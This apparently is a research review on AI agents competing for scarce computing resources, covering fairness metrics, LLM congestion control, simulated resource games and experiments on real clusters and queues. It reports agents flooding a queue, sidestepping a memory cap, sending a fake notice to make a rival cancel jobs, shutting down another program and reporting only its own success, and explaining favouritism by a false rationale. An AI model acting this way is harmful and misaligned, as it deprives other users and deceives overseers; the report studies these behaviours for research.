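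Queue length is useful only if the agent also knows how fast the queue moves. With 30 jobs ahead and two finishing each minute, the wait is about 15 minutes. But public information can lead agents to make the same choice at the same time. In one set-up used by Ezaki and colleagues, showing the request counts led all the rejected agents to switch to the other server at once. Usage figures for each named agent, unlike totals, may let agents hold back for a light user or retaliate against a heavy one.

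Agents that can talk could agree to take turns, which no other kind of feedback directly allows. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents settle on common practices, but says its success would depend on their prompts, their motivations and how inclined the model is to collaborate. A forum also lets agents mislead each other or form a group that shuts others out, so researchers should probably test the same agents without a forum first, then add one.

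### Measures

Suppose a run lasts *T* seconds, *n* agents take part, and the limiter admits *xᵢ* calls from agent *i*. Utilization is the share of capacity that the agents used:

$$U = \frac{\sum_{i} x_i}{rT}$$

If the bucket starts full and *b* is large, the denominator should be *b + rT*. Goodput counts only the calls that ended in completed useful work:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} x_i}{rT}$$

where *F* is the set of agents that finished their tasks. If an agent does several separate tasks, the sum should run over finished tasks instead.

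Jain's fairness index, named after the computer scientist Raj Jain, measures how evenly the agents shared the resource:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_{i} x_i\right)^2}{n \sum_{i} x_i^2}$$

It equals 1 when all agents get the same amount and 1/*n* when one agent gets everything. If *k* of the *n* agents share equally and the rest get nothing, it is *k*/*n*.

The waiting time of a call is the time from the agent's first attempt, *q*, to the attempt that succeeds, *a*. Over the *N* admitted calls, the average is

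$$\bar{w} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} (a_c - q_c)$$

The longest starvation is the longest time that any agent spent waiting for a single call. Here a call that never got through counts as waiting until the end of the run:

$$L = \max_{c}\,(a_c - q_c), \quad \text{with } a_c = T \text{ if the limiter never admitted call } c$$

These measures can disagree sharply. Suppose that in a ten-minute run, each of the twelve agents has a task that needs 100 calls. With the unlucky retry timing described earlier, six agents get every call they want and six get none. In a second case, the limiter serves all twelve in strict rotation.

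| Measure | Six agents get every call | Twelve agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization | 1 | 1 |
| Goodput | 1 | 0 |
| Jain's index | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average wait of admitted calls | 0.03 seconds | 6 seconds |
| Longest starvation | 600 seconds | 11 seconds |

Taking turns is perfectly fair, but after ten minutes no agent has finished, because each has made only 50 of its 100 calls. The unfair run completes six tasks in the same time. Its average wait looks short only because it excludes the six agents that never got through. If both runs continue for twenty minutes, all twelve agents finish in both, and goodput and Jain's index are 1 for each run. The researcher should therefore choose the run length before seeing any results, and report the measures over shorter periods as well as over the whole run.

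Jain's index also ignores need. An agent with a small task may get fewer calls than the others and still have enough. Dividing each agent's calls by the number it used when it ran alone corrects for this. Dividing by the number it asked for would wrongly make an agent that asked for far more than it needed appear deprived.

The last measure counts actions outside the intended interface, such as cancelling another agent's job, using a second account to get around the limit or changing the limiter's settings. With *m* such actions over *H* agent-hours, the rate is

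$$V = \frac{m}{H}$$

Twelve agents in a ten-minute run make up two agent-hours, so three actions outside the intended interface give a rate of 1.5 per agent-hour. The researcher has to define that interface before the run starts. A log of requests at the limiter will miss most of these actions, so the testbed also needs to record commands, running processes and changes to files and accounts. Because one agent in one bad run can produce dozens of such actions, it helps to report the share of runs with at least one.

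### Language models as congestion controllers

One study applied language models to congestion control, a problem in which both slow decisions and poor feedback matter. Congestion control rules let computers share internet links without coordinating directly. Each sender keeps a congestion window, the amount of data it may have in transit before it must wait for the receiver to confirm arrival. A larger window takes more of the link. If the windows together exceed what the link can carry, data queues, delays grow, and eventually some packets are lost. A standard rule called NewReno enlarges the window steadily until a packet is lost and then halves it.

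Qin, Wang and Shangguan (2026), in *CCA Reimagined*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini choose the window instead. The links existed only in ns-3, a network simulator, although they describe the work as an emulation-guided study. The senders used up no real bandwidth, so this was described contention, but simulating the packets is much more detailed than using the usual formula. One link ran at a constant 10 megabits a second. The other three followed recordings of mobile network speeds, which changed every five seconds over 120 seconds.

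In the first, more limited design, the program consulted the model only when delay rose above 112 milliseconds, and at most once every two seconds, so that the effect of one change could show up in the measurements before the next. NewReno ran as usual the rest of the time. In the second, more general design, the program consulted the model each time the sender received a set number of confirmations. On the constant link the number was 800, which a sender with the link to itself reached about once a second. The model could also respond to lost packets. In both designs it received its own window, delay and throughput, but no information about other senders. In the second it also received data on resent packets.

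The paper does not state whether the simulated clock kept running while GPT-4o-mini produced its answer. If the clock stopped, the simulation left out the delay the model would face on a real link.

Three senders then shared each link. With the limited design, their speeds kept fluctuating. In tests with one sender, the model in this design had only held the window steady or halved it, so all the window's growth came from NewReno. With the general design, the senders' speeds were uneven at first but became nearly equal.

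In a mixed test, two senders used the general design and the third used BBR, a congestion-control method that regularly speeds up to check for spare capacity. The table shows Jain's index, calculated from the average link share that Qin and colleagues report for each sender. The lowest possible value with three senders is 0.33.

| Senders | Constant link | Longisland | 7Train | QTrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
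| Three with the limited design | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Three with the general design | 0.978 | 0.990 | 0.996 | 0.959 |
| Two general, one BBR | 0.907 | 0.788 | 0.713 | 0.656 |

The design that never settled shared the link more evenly over the whole run on three of the four links, because its swings cancelled out in the average, while the general design's average included its uneven start. Qin and colleagues write that the averages of model-controlled senders differ by less than 5%, but they also report that on the QTrain link one sender with the general design got 42.3% and another got 27.3%. They give one figure for each sender and no variation between runs, so it is hard to know how much of the difference between the designs is chance.

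The convergence is weak evidence that the models chose to share. The general design's prompt told the model to maintain fairness across senders and to rebuild a very small window aggressively to catch up. The limited design's prompt had no such rules. The two designs also differed in when they called the model and what it could do, so the study cannot show which of these differences produced the convergence.

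BBR took the largest share on every link in the mixed test, from 48% on the constant link to 66% on QTrain. The researchers' explanation is that a sender sees almost the same rise in delay and fall in throughput whether the link has slowed down or a rival has arrived. Reducing the window is sensible when the link slows, but it gives capacity away when there is a rival. When they added an instruction to raise the window "like Bbr" whenever speed and window were both low, BBR's share on QTrain fell from 66.2% to 50.2%. Average delay there rose by less than 1%, from 88.80 to 89.54 milliseconds. Because one added sentence changed the result this much, the first outcome is weak evidence of how competitive the model is in general.

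The language model also does not account for all of the unfairness. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, tested BBR against CUBIC, another widely used rule, with no language model involved. They used Mininet, an emulator in which real programs send data over a link limited by software to 100 megabits a second, and ran each mix of ten senders three times, for 120 seconds each time. The BBR senders consistently took more than their share, especially when they were in the minority, and in many mixes the speeds kept oscillating.

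Stale information causes this oscillation too. Every ten seconds or so, BBR almost stops sending for 200 milliseconds so that the queue can empty and it can measure the link's delay without congestion. If CUBIC's data is still in the queue, the measurement comes out too high (by about 34% in one case), and BBR sends too aggressively until it measures again, about ten seconds later. Since a simple program can share a link this badly, a testbed needs runs in which fixed-rule programs take the agents' places. Without them, a researcher may blame the models for behaviour that almost anything using the resource would show.

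## What described games find about agents and scarce resources

Described games are one of two baselines for a testbed, along with fixed-rule programs. If agents crowd onto a real server, a researcher needs to know whether the same models crowd when the server exists only in a prompt. Five studies from 2026 show what to expect in described games. They differ in what an agent gains from the resource, which affects how far their results could apply to a real one.

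### Going or staying away

The simplest game comes from a puzzle that the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. People decide independently whether to go to a bar called El Farol, which is enjoyable only if it isn't too full. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* had groups of three or four agents play this game for 30 to 100 rounds, with room in the bar for one or two of them. The study included 43 runs and 154 agents in all.

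The prompt included the number of players, the bar's capacity, and an instruction to win as often as possible. An agent scored +1 if it went and there was room, or if it stayed away and the bar was too full. Otherwise it scored −1. Most prompts also included a personality, such as "You are cautious and prefer avoiding crowds." The agents saw recent attendance but could not talk to each other.

When four agents competed for two places at a bar, small models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5) in 72.5%. Four agents who each tossed a coin to decide whether to go would overload it in 31.25% of rounds. The researchers conclude that more capable models coordinate worse, but they acknowledge that personalities and the method of adding randomness may also have differed between the two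 groups.

The coin toss is also a demanding comparison, because it isn't what a self-interested player would do under this scoring rule. Going wins when at most one of the other three agents goes, and staying wins only when all three go. If each of the others goes with probability *p*, the two choices are equally good when

$$(1-p)^3 + 3p(1-p)^2 = p^3$$

which gives a *p* of about 0.65. Four agents who all randomize at that rate overload the bar in about 57% of rounds. The small models' 53.8% is close to this equilibrium, so they may simply have been pursuing the score they were given. The larger models' 72.5% is too high for that explanation.

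Personality, set by one or two sentences in the prompt, mattered more than model size. When three larger models competed for one place at the bar, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, about the same as if each agent had gone at random a third of the time. Contrarian agents overloaded it in 70% of rounds, agents who believed that patterns repeat in 81%, and optimists in 89%.

The researchers also sorted the 154 agents into three types by their behaviour.

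| Type | Share of agents | Rounds in which they asked for a place | Longest wait for a place, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 35.0 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 73.5 rounds |

None of the types matched a calibrated randomizer, an agent that goes at random just often enough to fill the bar on average. This is only weak evidence that no agent behaved that way, because the researchers set the sorting method to produce three types, and it pooled runs with different capacities without accounting for capacity. Going half the time is calibrated when four agents share two places but too often when three agents share one, and the method could not distinguish these cases.

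### Seven small models and a claim to be real

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* used the same scoring rule with seven much smaller models (124 to 410 million parameters) from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families. It varied how diverse the models were, whether they learned, whether they formed groups, and the number of places (one to six). Most configurations ran for 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds. The author calculated the results for the two simplest configurations instead of running them.

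There was no task wording. Each model received a string of digits, such as "3,1,2,4,", which recorded recent demand, and predicted the next digit. A program then added up the probabilities the model gave to every digit from zero to the capacity. The total, *q*, was the model's forecast of the chance that there would be room. The program combined it with a number *d* between 0 and 1, the agent's disposition:

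$$p = dq + (1-d)(1-q)$$

The program then had the agent ask for a place with probability *p*. An agent with a *d* of 1 followed its model's forecast, and one with a *d* of 0 did the opposite. The program learned by adjusting *d*, and it also grouped agents with similar dispositions.

When there were places for fewer than about half of the agents, the simplest population, in which each agent asked for a place with a probability equal to capacity divided by group size, overloaded the resource least. With more places, the diverse agents that learned did best. Forming groups helped only under scarcity. Among 15 agents, it lowered the overload rate by 11.9 percentage points when there were six places and raised it by 8.9 points when there were ten.

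The author presents the models as "autonomous physical AI-agents competing for real resources". But capacity was a number in the program that the models never saw, and no model lost anything it needed when demand exceeded capacity. Each full set of runs did use a real resource, about 90 minutes on one graphics processor, but the models did not compete for it. They also had no goal or tools, so they were more forecasters in a simulation than agents. The author names tests on physical devices as a natural next step.

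Another problem is that the scoring rule counts holding back from an overloaded system as a win, so agents can score well without getting the resource. With one place for seven agents, the system was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of the time when groups could form. Asking for the place can win only in the other 8.5% of rounds, so at least 75 of those 84 percentage points came from holding back. On a real server, an agent that holds back during an overload avoids a wasted request, but its work is still not done.

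### A server that recovers before its report does

In the two-server experiments by Ezaki and colleagues at the University of Tokyo, agents gained only by completing a job. Sixteen agents each had one job and four rounds to complete it. In each round, an agent could choose server A, choose server B or wait. Server B could process two jobs in every round, while server A was down for two rounds and then came back with room for six. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which ones it accepted.

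The agents' shared capacity report was two rounds old, so it still listed server A as unavailable in the last two rounds, when the server was working again. The servers could process 20 jobs over the four rounds, and the load ratio was 0.8, so every job could have finished. A group that used only server B could finish at most eight jobs.

The prompt began "You operate one client's jobs in a simulated processing service", which disclosed that the service wasn't real. It instructed each agent to complete as many of its own client's jobs as possible before the deadline.

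The main experiment had 288 episodes, 12 for each of 24 conditions. Half used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and half used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, both with little or no reasoning. Ezaki and colleagues varied three other things:

- **The instruction.** The base version gave the rules. A second version added a 73-word reminder of rules already in the prompt. A third added a 69-word recovery description, which explained that server A might start at zero, could recover once to a capacity of six, and would then stay up. It did not say when this would happen or tell agents to try the server.
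- **The report layout.** A compact layout put one date on the whole report. An expanded layout dated each server's figures separately and repeated them.
- **Request counts.** Agents either saw or did not see how many requests each server had received, accepted and rejected in the previous round.

With the base instruction and no request counts, groups missed between 59% and 74% of their deadlines. They would have missed 50% if they had used only server B from the start. They probably did worse because the first two reports still showed server A with its old capacity of six, which led them to send requests to a server that was down.

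Without request counts, the recovery description reduced missed deadlines by 29.2 percentage points for Luna and 36.5 for Haiku, compared with the reminder. The reminder was about as long as the description, so extra text alone can't explain the difference. The most striking case was Luna with the compact report and request counts. Its groups missed 60.9% of deadlines with the base instruction, 51.6% with the reminder and 6.8% with the recovery description. A repeat with new seeds gave 62.5%, 54.7% and 7.8%.

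Agents could also learn from request counts that server A had recovered, if one of them had tried it. Haiku groups given the base instruction and the expanded report missed 19.8% of deadlines when they saw the counts and 74.0% when they did not.

### Separating discovery, evidence and crowding

Agents in these episodes could miss deadlines because nobody tried the recovered server, because the others did not act on a success there, or because too many went there at once. The totals can therefore be misleading. Among Haiku agents given the recovery description and no counts, groups with the expanded report sent 22 requests to server A in the third round, while groups with the compact report sent 8. The groups with the expanded report still missed more deadlines, 40.1% against 24.0%, because in the last round they sent only 2 requests to server A and the groups with the compact report sent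 59.

Ezaki and colleagues had a program play the opening rounds so that every group reached the decision under study with the same history. The agents' records listed the program's moves as the agents' own. The researchers also matched groups by random seed, which fixed the results of the servers' lotteries. Any difference between two groups with the same seed therefore came from the condition or from the models' own randomness.

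The first test measured only whether agents would discover that a server had recovered. The program sent every agent to server B for two rounds, which left 12 jobs. Server A had just recovered, and no agent had tried it. With the base instruction or the reminder, none of 1,152 decisions went to server A. With the recovery description and the compact report, Luna chose it 0.7% of the time and Haiku 1.4%. With the expanded report, Luna chose it 58.3% of the time and Haiku 99.3%. The compact and expanded reports contained identical figures, and most of the change came from dating each server's figures separately.

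The second test isolated the agents' use of evidence. This time the program sent one agent to server A in the third round, where it succeeded, and the rest to server B. Nine agents remained, with one round to go. The two versions of the prompt differed only in whether they included a record of the success at server A. The table gives the percentage of agents that chose server A without the record, then with it.

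| Model and report | Base instruction | Reminder | Recovery description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, compact | 0 → 60 | 0 → 56 | 8 → 74 |
| Luna, expanded | 9 → 97 | 0 → 97 | 27 → 98 |
| Haiku, compact | 0 → 1 | 0 → 100 | 24 → 100 |
| Haiku, expanded | 0 → 53 | 0 → 100 | 26 → 100 |

With the reminder, none of the Haiku agents tried server A on their own, but all of them chose it once they saw the record of a success there. When agents had the compact report, adding the reminder moved Haiku from almost never using the evidence to always using it, even though the reminder contained no new facts.

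The third question was how well the nine agents spread themselves across the servers. The best split would have finished eight jobs, as in the earlier worked example. In all 24 Haiku groups that had both the recovery description and the success record, every agent chose server A, so each group finished six jobs and server B went unused. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned for longer, did the same in another 24 groups. Luna came closest to the best result when it had the compact report. About three quarters of its agents chose server A, and its groups finished 7.33 jobs on average.

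These agents could not copy each other because none saw what the others chose. They all read the same prompt, so they all had the same probability of choosing server A. Ezaki and colleagues checked this by estimating each condition's probabilities from 11 groups and predicting how many jobs the twelfth would finish. Across 72 conditions, the average prediction was within 0.03 jobs of the average result. When told that nine agents remained, Haiku still chose server A every time, and Luna crowded more with one report layout and less with the other.

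Crowding did not reduce the number of jobs finished when the group had spare capacity or time. With six jobs left instead of nine, or with a second round in which to retry, groups whose agents all chose server A still finished every job they could have finished.

In these tests, every group in the same condition read an identical prompt, so 12 groups amount to only 12 repeats of one situation. The answers also changed between dates. Given the same prompt, Luna tried server A 58.3%, 59.0% and 41.0% of the time in three batches.

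### Different numbers for different agents

If identical inputs cause the crowding, different inputs should reduce it. Ezaki and colleagues added a random number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt, without explaining what it was for. To check that the differences between the numbers mattered, and not just the presence of a number, they compared 24 groups of nine agents in each of three conditions. The last two conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together. The table gives the average number of jobs finished, out of a possible eight.

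| Model | No number | Same number for the whole group | Different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

Sol chose server A 160 times out of 216 when groups shared a number and 158 times when they did not. But with a shared number, agents in the same group mostly chose the same server. Seventeen groups sent every request to server A, and the other seven sent most of theirs to server B and finished only two to four jobs. With different numbers, nine groups finished all eight jobs.

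Sol seems to have chosen a server by whether its number was above a threshold. In an earlier test, it never chose server B when its number was below 0.7 (150 decisions) and chose it in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was higher. Haiku ignored its number until the prompt told agents with numbers below 0.22 to use server B and let the others decide freely. With that rule, Haiku's groups rose from 6.00 finished jobs to 7.33. Luna's groups fell from 6.25 to 5.25 because more than half of the agents who were free to choose also went to server B.

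Agents on a real server may well receive inputs that differ from one another by accident, since their files, error messages and response times will differ. Some of the crowding in described games could therefore disappear on a real server because of these inputs, without any change in the models. A fair comparison has to give agents equally varied inputs in both versions.

### Reserves that run down and shares that agents buy

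In the games described so far, what agents use in one round does not reduce what is available in the next. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) instead studied a shared energy reserve that refills more slowly when it is nearly empty. In each of the 180 runs, four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite or Grok 4.3) each managed a household with solar power for 24 rounds.

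Each agent's prompt set the goal of keeping its own electricity running throughout the simulation. The prompt included a warning that drawing heavily on the reserve could reduce future capacity for everyone, but no instruction to protect the reserve. In each round, an agent chose how much energy to store, how much to give to the reserve, how much to request from it, and how much of its own demand to cut. It saw the reserve's current level but not what the other agents had done.

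With *S* kilowatt-hours in a reserve that can hold *K*, the refill in each round is

$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

which peaks at *rK*/4 when the reserve is half full. The households together needed 11 kilowatt-hours a round from it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed *r* so that this demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the peak refill, a kind of load ratio. They then measured the reserve gap, the average fraction by which the reserve fell below the half-full level. The table gives the average gap over ten runs, with each model on low reasoning effort.

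| Model | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy until demand passed the peak refill, and then ran it down. When demand was 1.2 times the peak refill, they nearly emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, typically after 14 to 20 rounds. At that level, demand exceeded the peak refill of 9.17 kilowatt-hours by only 1.83, or about 0.46 per household, less than 5% of a household's night-time use. Cutting use by that much would have kept the reserve roughly level, ignoring wear on the storage.

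Selfishness alone does not explain the failure. The researchers calculated that four self-interested households would preserve the reserve if they valued each later round at 95% of the one before. At 90%, the households would drain it about as badly as the models did, with gaps of 0.356 and 0.582 at the two higher ratios. The models therefore acted like impatient players, though the researchers say that poor planning or misunderstanding how the reserve refills could produce the same behavior. More reasoning effort cut Gemini's gap at 1.2 from 0.455 to 0.102 but did not clearly change the other two.

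This result applies to few computing resources. A token bucket refills at the same rate no matter how empty it is, so heavy use today does not lower tomorrow's capacity. The closest match is the type of limiter described earlier that counts refused attempts.

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents buy shares of a resource instead. They used the Kelly mechanism, named after the mathematician Frank Kelly, in which each agent names a bid, pays it and receives a share equal to its bid divided by the total. The agents ran on Google's Gemini Pro. If the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents, an agent that bids *x* against a rival's *y* gains

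$$\frac{2x}{x+y} - x$$

At equilibrium both agents bid 0.5 and each gains 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half of the resource but gains 0.9. The lower bids reduce the income of whoever collects the payments and don't improve how the resource is used. So the price of anarchy is 2 measured by the agents' gains and 1 measured only by the value they get from the resource.

The outcome depended on the prompt. Yao and colleagues report, without giving figures or the number of runs, that agents told to maximize their gain "for THIS round only" and not to consider future rounds all eventually reached the equilibrium. With a prompt about total gain over many rounds, agents changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on their random first bids.

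A third prompt led two agents to bid low and come close to the best joint result in three trials of ten rounds each. The prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, suggested signalling with a low bid, and recommended punishing a rival who exploited that bid. The trials show that the model can follow a cooperative plan, but not that it would think of one without being told. Agents behaved erratically when the researchers showed them only the total of all bids, although that total is all they need to work out their best bid.

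### Moves that no menu offers

| Study | Group size and rounds | Runs | What an agent could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* | 3 or 4 agents, 30–100 rounds | 43 | Go or stay |
| *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* | Mainly 7 agents, 500 rounds | 20 for each simulated setting | Forecast demand; a program then decided |
| Ezaki and colleagues | 16 agents, 4 rounds | 288 in the main experiment | Server A, server B or wait |
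| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | 4 agents, 24 rounds | 180 | Set four amounts of energy |
| Yao and colleagues | 2 agents, 10 rounds, with the cooperative prompt | 3 with that prompt | Name a bid |

The entries in the last column determined what each study could find. In the energy game, for example, the program capped an agent's request at the demand left after it used its own battery. Agents therefore could not exaggerate their needs to get a larger share when the reserve ran short, which is tempting in any system that cuts all requests in proportion.

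The Tokyo experiments allowed each agent one request per round. With two real servers, an agent could send its job to both. If all nine remaining agents did so, server A would accept six jobs and server B would accept two of the nine at random. Each of those two would have a one-in-three chance of being a job that server A had rejected, so the group would finish about 6.67 jobs on average. That is better than the six it finishes when everyone chooses server A, but the servers would receive twice as many requests and do some jobs twice. Sending jobs to both servers would also have solved the discovery problem, because an agent could have tested server A without giving up its chance at server B.

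Agents in these games could not talk to each other, cancel a rival's job or leave a script running. The rate of actions outside the intended interface is therefore zero in all five studies, so the rate is not evidence of how the models would behave with a command line or in the tests on real resources.

The program in the Tokyo experiments treated any invalid answer, including a refusal, as a decision to wait. When agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 saw the unexplained random number, they refused to answer 72 times out of 216, and each time the program made the agent wait. It would also have made an agent wait for replying with a proposal to take turns.

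## What agents did when the resource was real

Agents on real machines can do things that were not on the menus of the described games, such as leaving a script running or shutting down a rival's program. Agents did both in tests with real queues, clusters, servers and code repositories. Some of these tests were designed to study contention. In others, contention arose during an experiment about something else, and the researchers reported the incidents they happened to notice.

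### Flooding a job queue

Anthropic studied contention directly in the job-queue test mentioned earlier, where the system had limited bandwidth. In one run, the agents' scripts each asked for a place 30 times a second and sent 2.4 million requests in total to get 117 jobs accepted.

Anthropic did not publish the number of agents, the models they ran on, the bandwidth, the length of the run or the number of runs, so it is hard to judge how bad the result was. One program making 30 requests a second needs about 22 hours to reach 2.4 million requests, while ten such programs need a little over two hours. The missing capacity figure matters more. If the system could accept only 117 jobs in that time, the excess requests put load on the server but did not reduce the work the group finished. If it could have accepted 1,000, most of its capacity was wasted.

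Anthropic treats the flood as a case of conformity. Agents built on the same model and placed in the same situation tend to act alike, so if one makes a bad decision, the others probably will too. That may be part of the explanation, but incentives could produce the same result. In the earlier twelve-agent example, an agent gained by running a retry script when the others didn't, and an agent that held back lost places to those that ran one. Very different agents could therefore flood the queue too. Testing a mixture of models would help separate the two explanations.

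### Reserving memory that cost nothing

Competition for GPUs was a by-product of RSI Arena, which Huang and colleagues used to study whether agents could train useful language models by themselves. They had the ten agents share a cluster of 64 GPUs partly because researchers in a real laboratory also wait in queues.

The earlier arithmetic gave load ratios of 2.5 for the agents' GPU limits and about 1.09 for their budgets. But the ten agents never all worked at the same time. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped at hour 12 after judging its model satisfactory, and MiniMax M3.1 Flash and Step 5 Preview joined at hours 48 and 53. The table shows the most GPUs that the agents working at a given time could have held.

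| Hours | Agents at work | Most GPUs they could hold | Load ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | 8 | 128 | 2.00 |
| 12–48 | 7 | 112 | 1.75 |
| 48–53 | 8 | 128 | 2.00 |
| 53–102 | 9 | 144 | 2.25 |
| 102–128 | 8 | 128 | 2.00 |

In the last 16 hours, seven of the remaining eight agents ended their own sessions and the last worked until the deadline.

The agents used 69% of the GPU-hours in their combined budgets, leaving 3,095 unspent. Gemini and Grok 4.7 accounted for more than half of the unspent hours. Gemini left 981, and Grok 4.7 left 698 when it ran out of credit for its own model calls at hour 102. Neither stopped because GPUs were scarce. The other eight agents used 82% of their budgets.

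After the two late agents joined, the organizers noticed that GPU use had fallen sharply, and they looked at what each job had reserved. Jobs on this cluster reserve both GPUs and host memory, the main memory of the machine that contains the GPUs. The platform charged agents for GPU-hours but not for host memory. On one machine, MiniMax M3.1 Flash was running four jobs that each used one GPU and reserved 120 gigabytes of host memory. Together they reserved so much memory that four other GPUs on the machine stood idle and a GLM-5.3 job could not start.

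In the 24 hours before the organizers stepped in, eight of the nine agents still at work contributed to the problem by submitting 427 jobs that asked for more than 64 gigabytes per GPU.

Some of the requests that look like hoarding were probably necessary. Several agents lost hours to memory errors. Muse Spark 1.3 gave up one kind of training after running out of host memory, and Kimi K3 moved its optimizer state, the running statistics that guide each training update, from the GPUs to the processor's memory. Huang and colleagues do not report how much of the reserved memory the jobs used, so readers cannot tell which requests were necessary and which were only cautious. An agent that has just lost a job to a memory error has a good reason to request plenty of memory when large requests carry no penalty, and it may not know that its request blocks anyone.

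The organizers then capped host memory at 64 gigabytes per GPU. One minute later, Grok 4.7 changed its evaluation jobs from one GPU with 80 gigabytes to two GPUs with 120. The new rule allowed a two-GPU job up to 128 gigabytes, so the agent got more memory than before and also occupied a second GPU. Its jobs now used twice as many GPU-hours for the same running time, but it had hundreds to spare. Before the cap, GPUs had stood idle for lack of memory. If the jobs did not need the second GPU, it was now idle because the agent was holding it to get memory. Huang and colleagues don't say whether the jobs used it.

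The organizers metered the resource they considered scarce, but a resource they had not metered ran short. Three of the 11 agents in *HiveMind* failed for a similar reason. The developers attributed the failures to a shortage of connections, not tokens.

Queues and preemptions also affected the agents' work. One of Kimi K3's jobs needed eight GPUs and waited 30 hours and 43 minutes to start, about a fifth of the six days. The next five jobs of that size ran out of memory. Of the 5,391 jobs the agents submitted, 73% completed, 12% (about 650) were preempted, 8% were cancelled and 6% failed. Huang and colleagues give no average waiting time, so that wait may be exceptional.

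In RSI Arena, agents that got more GPU time did not tend to produce better models. Across the ten agents, GPU-hours used had a correlation of −0.21 with people's ratings of the finished models and −0.01 with progress on benchmarks. With so few agents, chance could explain both differences from zero. Gemini used 19 GPU-hours, and people preferred its model to two others whose agents had used about 1,000 each. Losing the competition for GPUs therefore did little harm to an agent's results, so RSI Arena is a weak test of how agents compete for something they badly need.

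Each agent ran once, with one base model. The second stage was the closest thing to a repeat. The same agents had three more days and 500 GPU-hours each to improve their models, but they started from their earlier work and had feedback from human users. The load ratio over the whole stage was again about 1.09, and the agents used 2,880 GPU-hours, or 62.5% of what the cluster could supply.

### Giving up places for a newcomer

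In RSI Arena, the agents could affect each other only through the cluster. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) put two agents on one Slurm queue and also let them exchange messages. The queue was one of seven settings they used to test whether models act considerately towards other models.

The queue had just enough capacity for the first agent to finish its jobs by the deadline, a load ratio of 1. A second agent then arrived, which raised the ratio. The second agent could run nothing unless the first paused or cancelled some of its waiting jobs. Cassel and colleagues recorded how many places, if any, the first agent gave up. They tested five models, each in both roles: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

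Grok was the most willing to give up places, followed by GPT, with the other three close together below them. The gap between the most and least willing models was 17 percentage points. Claude showed the most consideration across all seven settings, but more often by comforting and encouraging others than by giving things up. The ranking may not carry over to other situations. The agent that doubled its GPU request after the memory cap in RSI Arena was Grok 4.7, a later version of the most generous model.

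Generosity isn't clearly right here, because the first agent's user had asked for a set of jobs by a deadline, and every place the agent gave away put that at risk. Cassel and colleagues list this kind of departure from instructions as a possible safety concern. Designers of a testbed that scores agents on how much they share need to decide in advance what the agents owe their users.

When the first agent refused, the newcomer occasionally tried to cheat. In one case, a Gemini agent sent a Kimi agent a fake official notice that the exercise was over, with a request to cancel its jobs. Agents that received such messages generally recognized that the other agent had sent them.

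A rival's name can affect how an agent treats it more than its behaviour does. In a related procurement setting, Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of sessions when the researchers labelled it as Claude Opus 4.8, but gave them to Opus 4.8 in only 15% of sessions when they labelled it as GPT-5.5. Claude seldom cited the label. It usually said that it gave to peers labelled as Claude because doing so was efficient, and that it refused others because it needed to focus on its own task. Researchers who run different models against each other should therefore probably hide the models' names or assign them at random, and should not rely on the agents' explanations.

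### Pushing out whoever got there first

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what an agent does when its task needs a resource that an ordinary program is already using for useful work. Its 268 cases cover 55 types of resource, from network ports and file locks to disk space and GPU memory, and each ran in a Docker container. In one run, GPT-5.5 was told to start a training job and found another program using the GPU to serve a model. It shut that program down, started the training, and reported only that the training was running.

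Xie and colleagues took unusual care to verify that each conflict was real. They accepted a case only if the new task succeeded when the resource was free, was blocked or slowed while the incumbent held it, and succeeded again once the incumbent released it. They also checked that the incumbent was healthy at the start. Other testbeds could adopt these checks, which rule out cases where the task itself was broken.

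The study covered 17 models in 30 model-harness combinations, mostly with one run per case, for a total of about 8,000 runs before exclusions. In 44.5% of them, the agent finished its task and the incumbent failed. The table lists this outcome separately from deliberate interference, which a language model identified by reading the record of each run. The researchers checked 50 cases by hand and found the language model 98% accurate.

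| Type of conflict | Agent deliberately interfered | Agent's task succeeded and incumbent failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared settings or files that an agent can silently replace | 69.4% | 54.3% |
| Locks and reservations | 52.5% | 54.5% |
| Names, ports or paths that only one program can use | 84.0% | 48.6% |
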